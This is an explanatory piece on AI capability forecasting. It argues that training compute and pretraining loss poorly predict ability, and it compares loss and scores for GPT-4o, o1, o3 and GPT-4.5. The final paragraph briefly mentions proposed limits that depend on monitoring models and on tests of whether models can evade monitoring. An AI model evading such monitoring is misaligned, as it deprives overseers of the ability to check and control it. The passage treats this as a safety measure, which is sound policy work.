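Training computation used to be a convenient guide to a model's ability because outsiders could estimate it and scaling laws related it to the loss. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on those laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in ability in recent years, although computation is still perhaps the most important resource for research. Public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models have typically been too high. IT Home's *Anthropic Responds to OpenAI's "AI Speed Limit" Proposal* reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

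The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year, and another that the whole process of building a model becomes ten times as efficient. Over three years, efficiency would grow 27-fold by the first estimate and 1,000-fold by the second. If AI is now speeding up the search for better algorithms, forecasts based on even a well-measured past rate may be too low.

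Pretraining loss avoids part of this problem, because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. Kaplan notes that it can still forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, as these OpenAI models from his comparison show. Their scores are on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
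|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores differed by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both o1 and o3.

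Researchers also cannot tell from an accurate forecast of the loss which abilities will come with it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the company's models developed major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity as their loss fell below 0.8. He adds that nobody could have been sure beforehand that those abilities would appear at that level. He still proposes limits based partly on loss, which companies would cross only once they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. He would also track scores after all training is complete, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up research.
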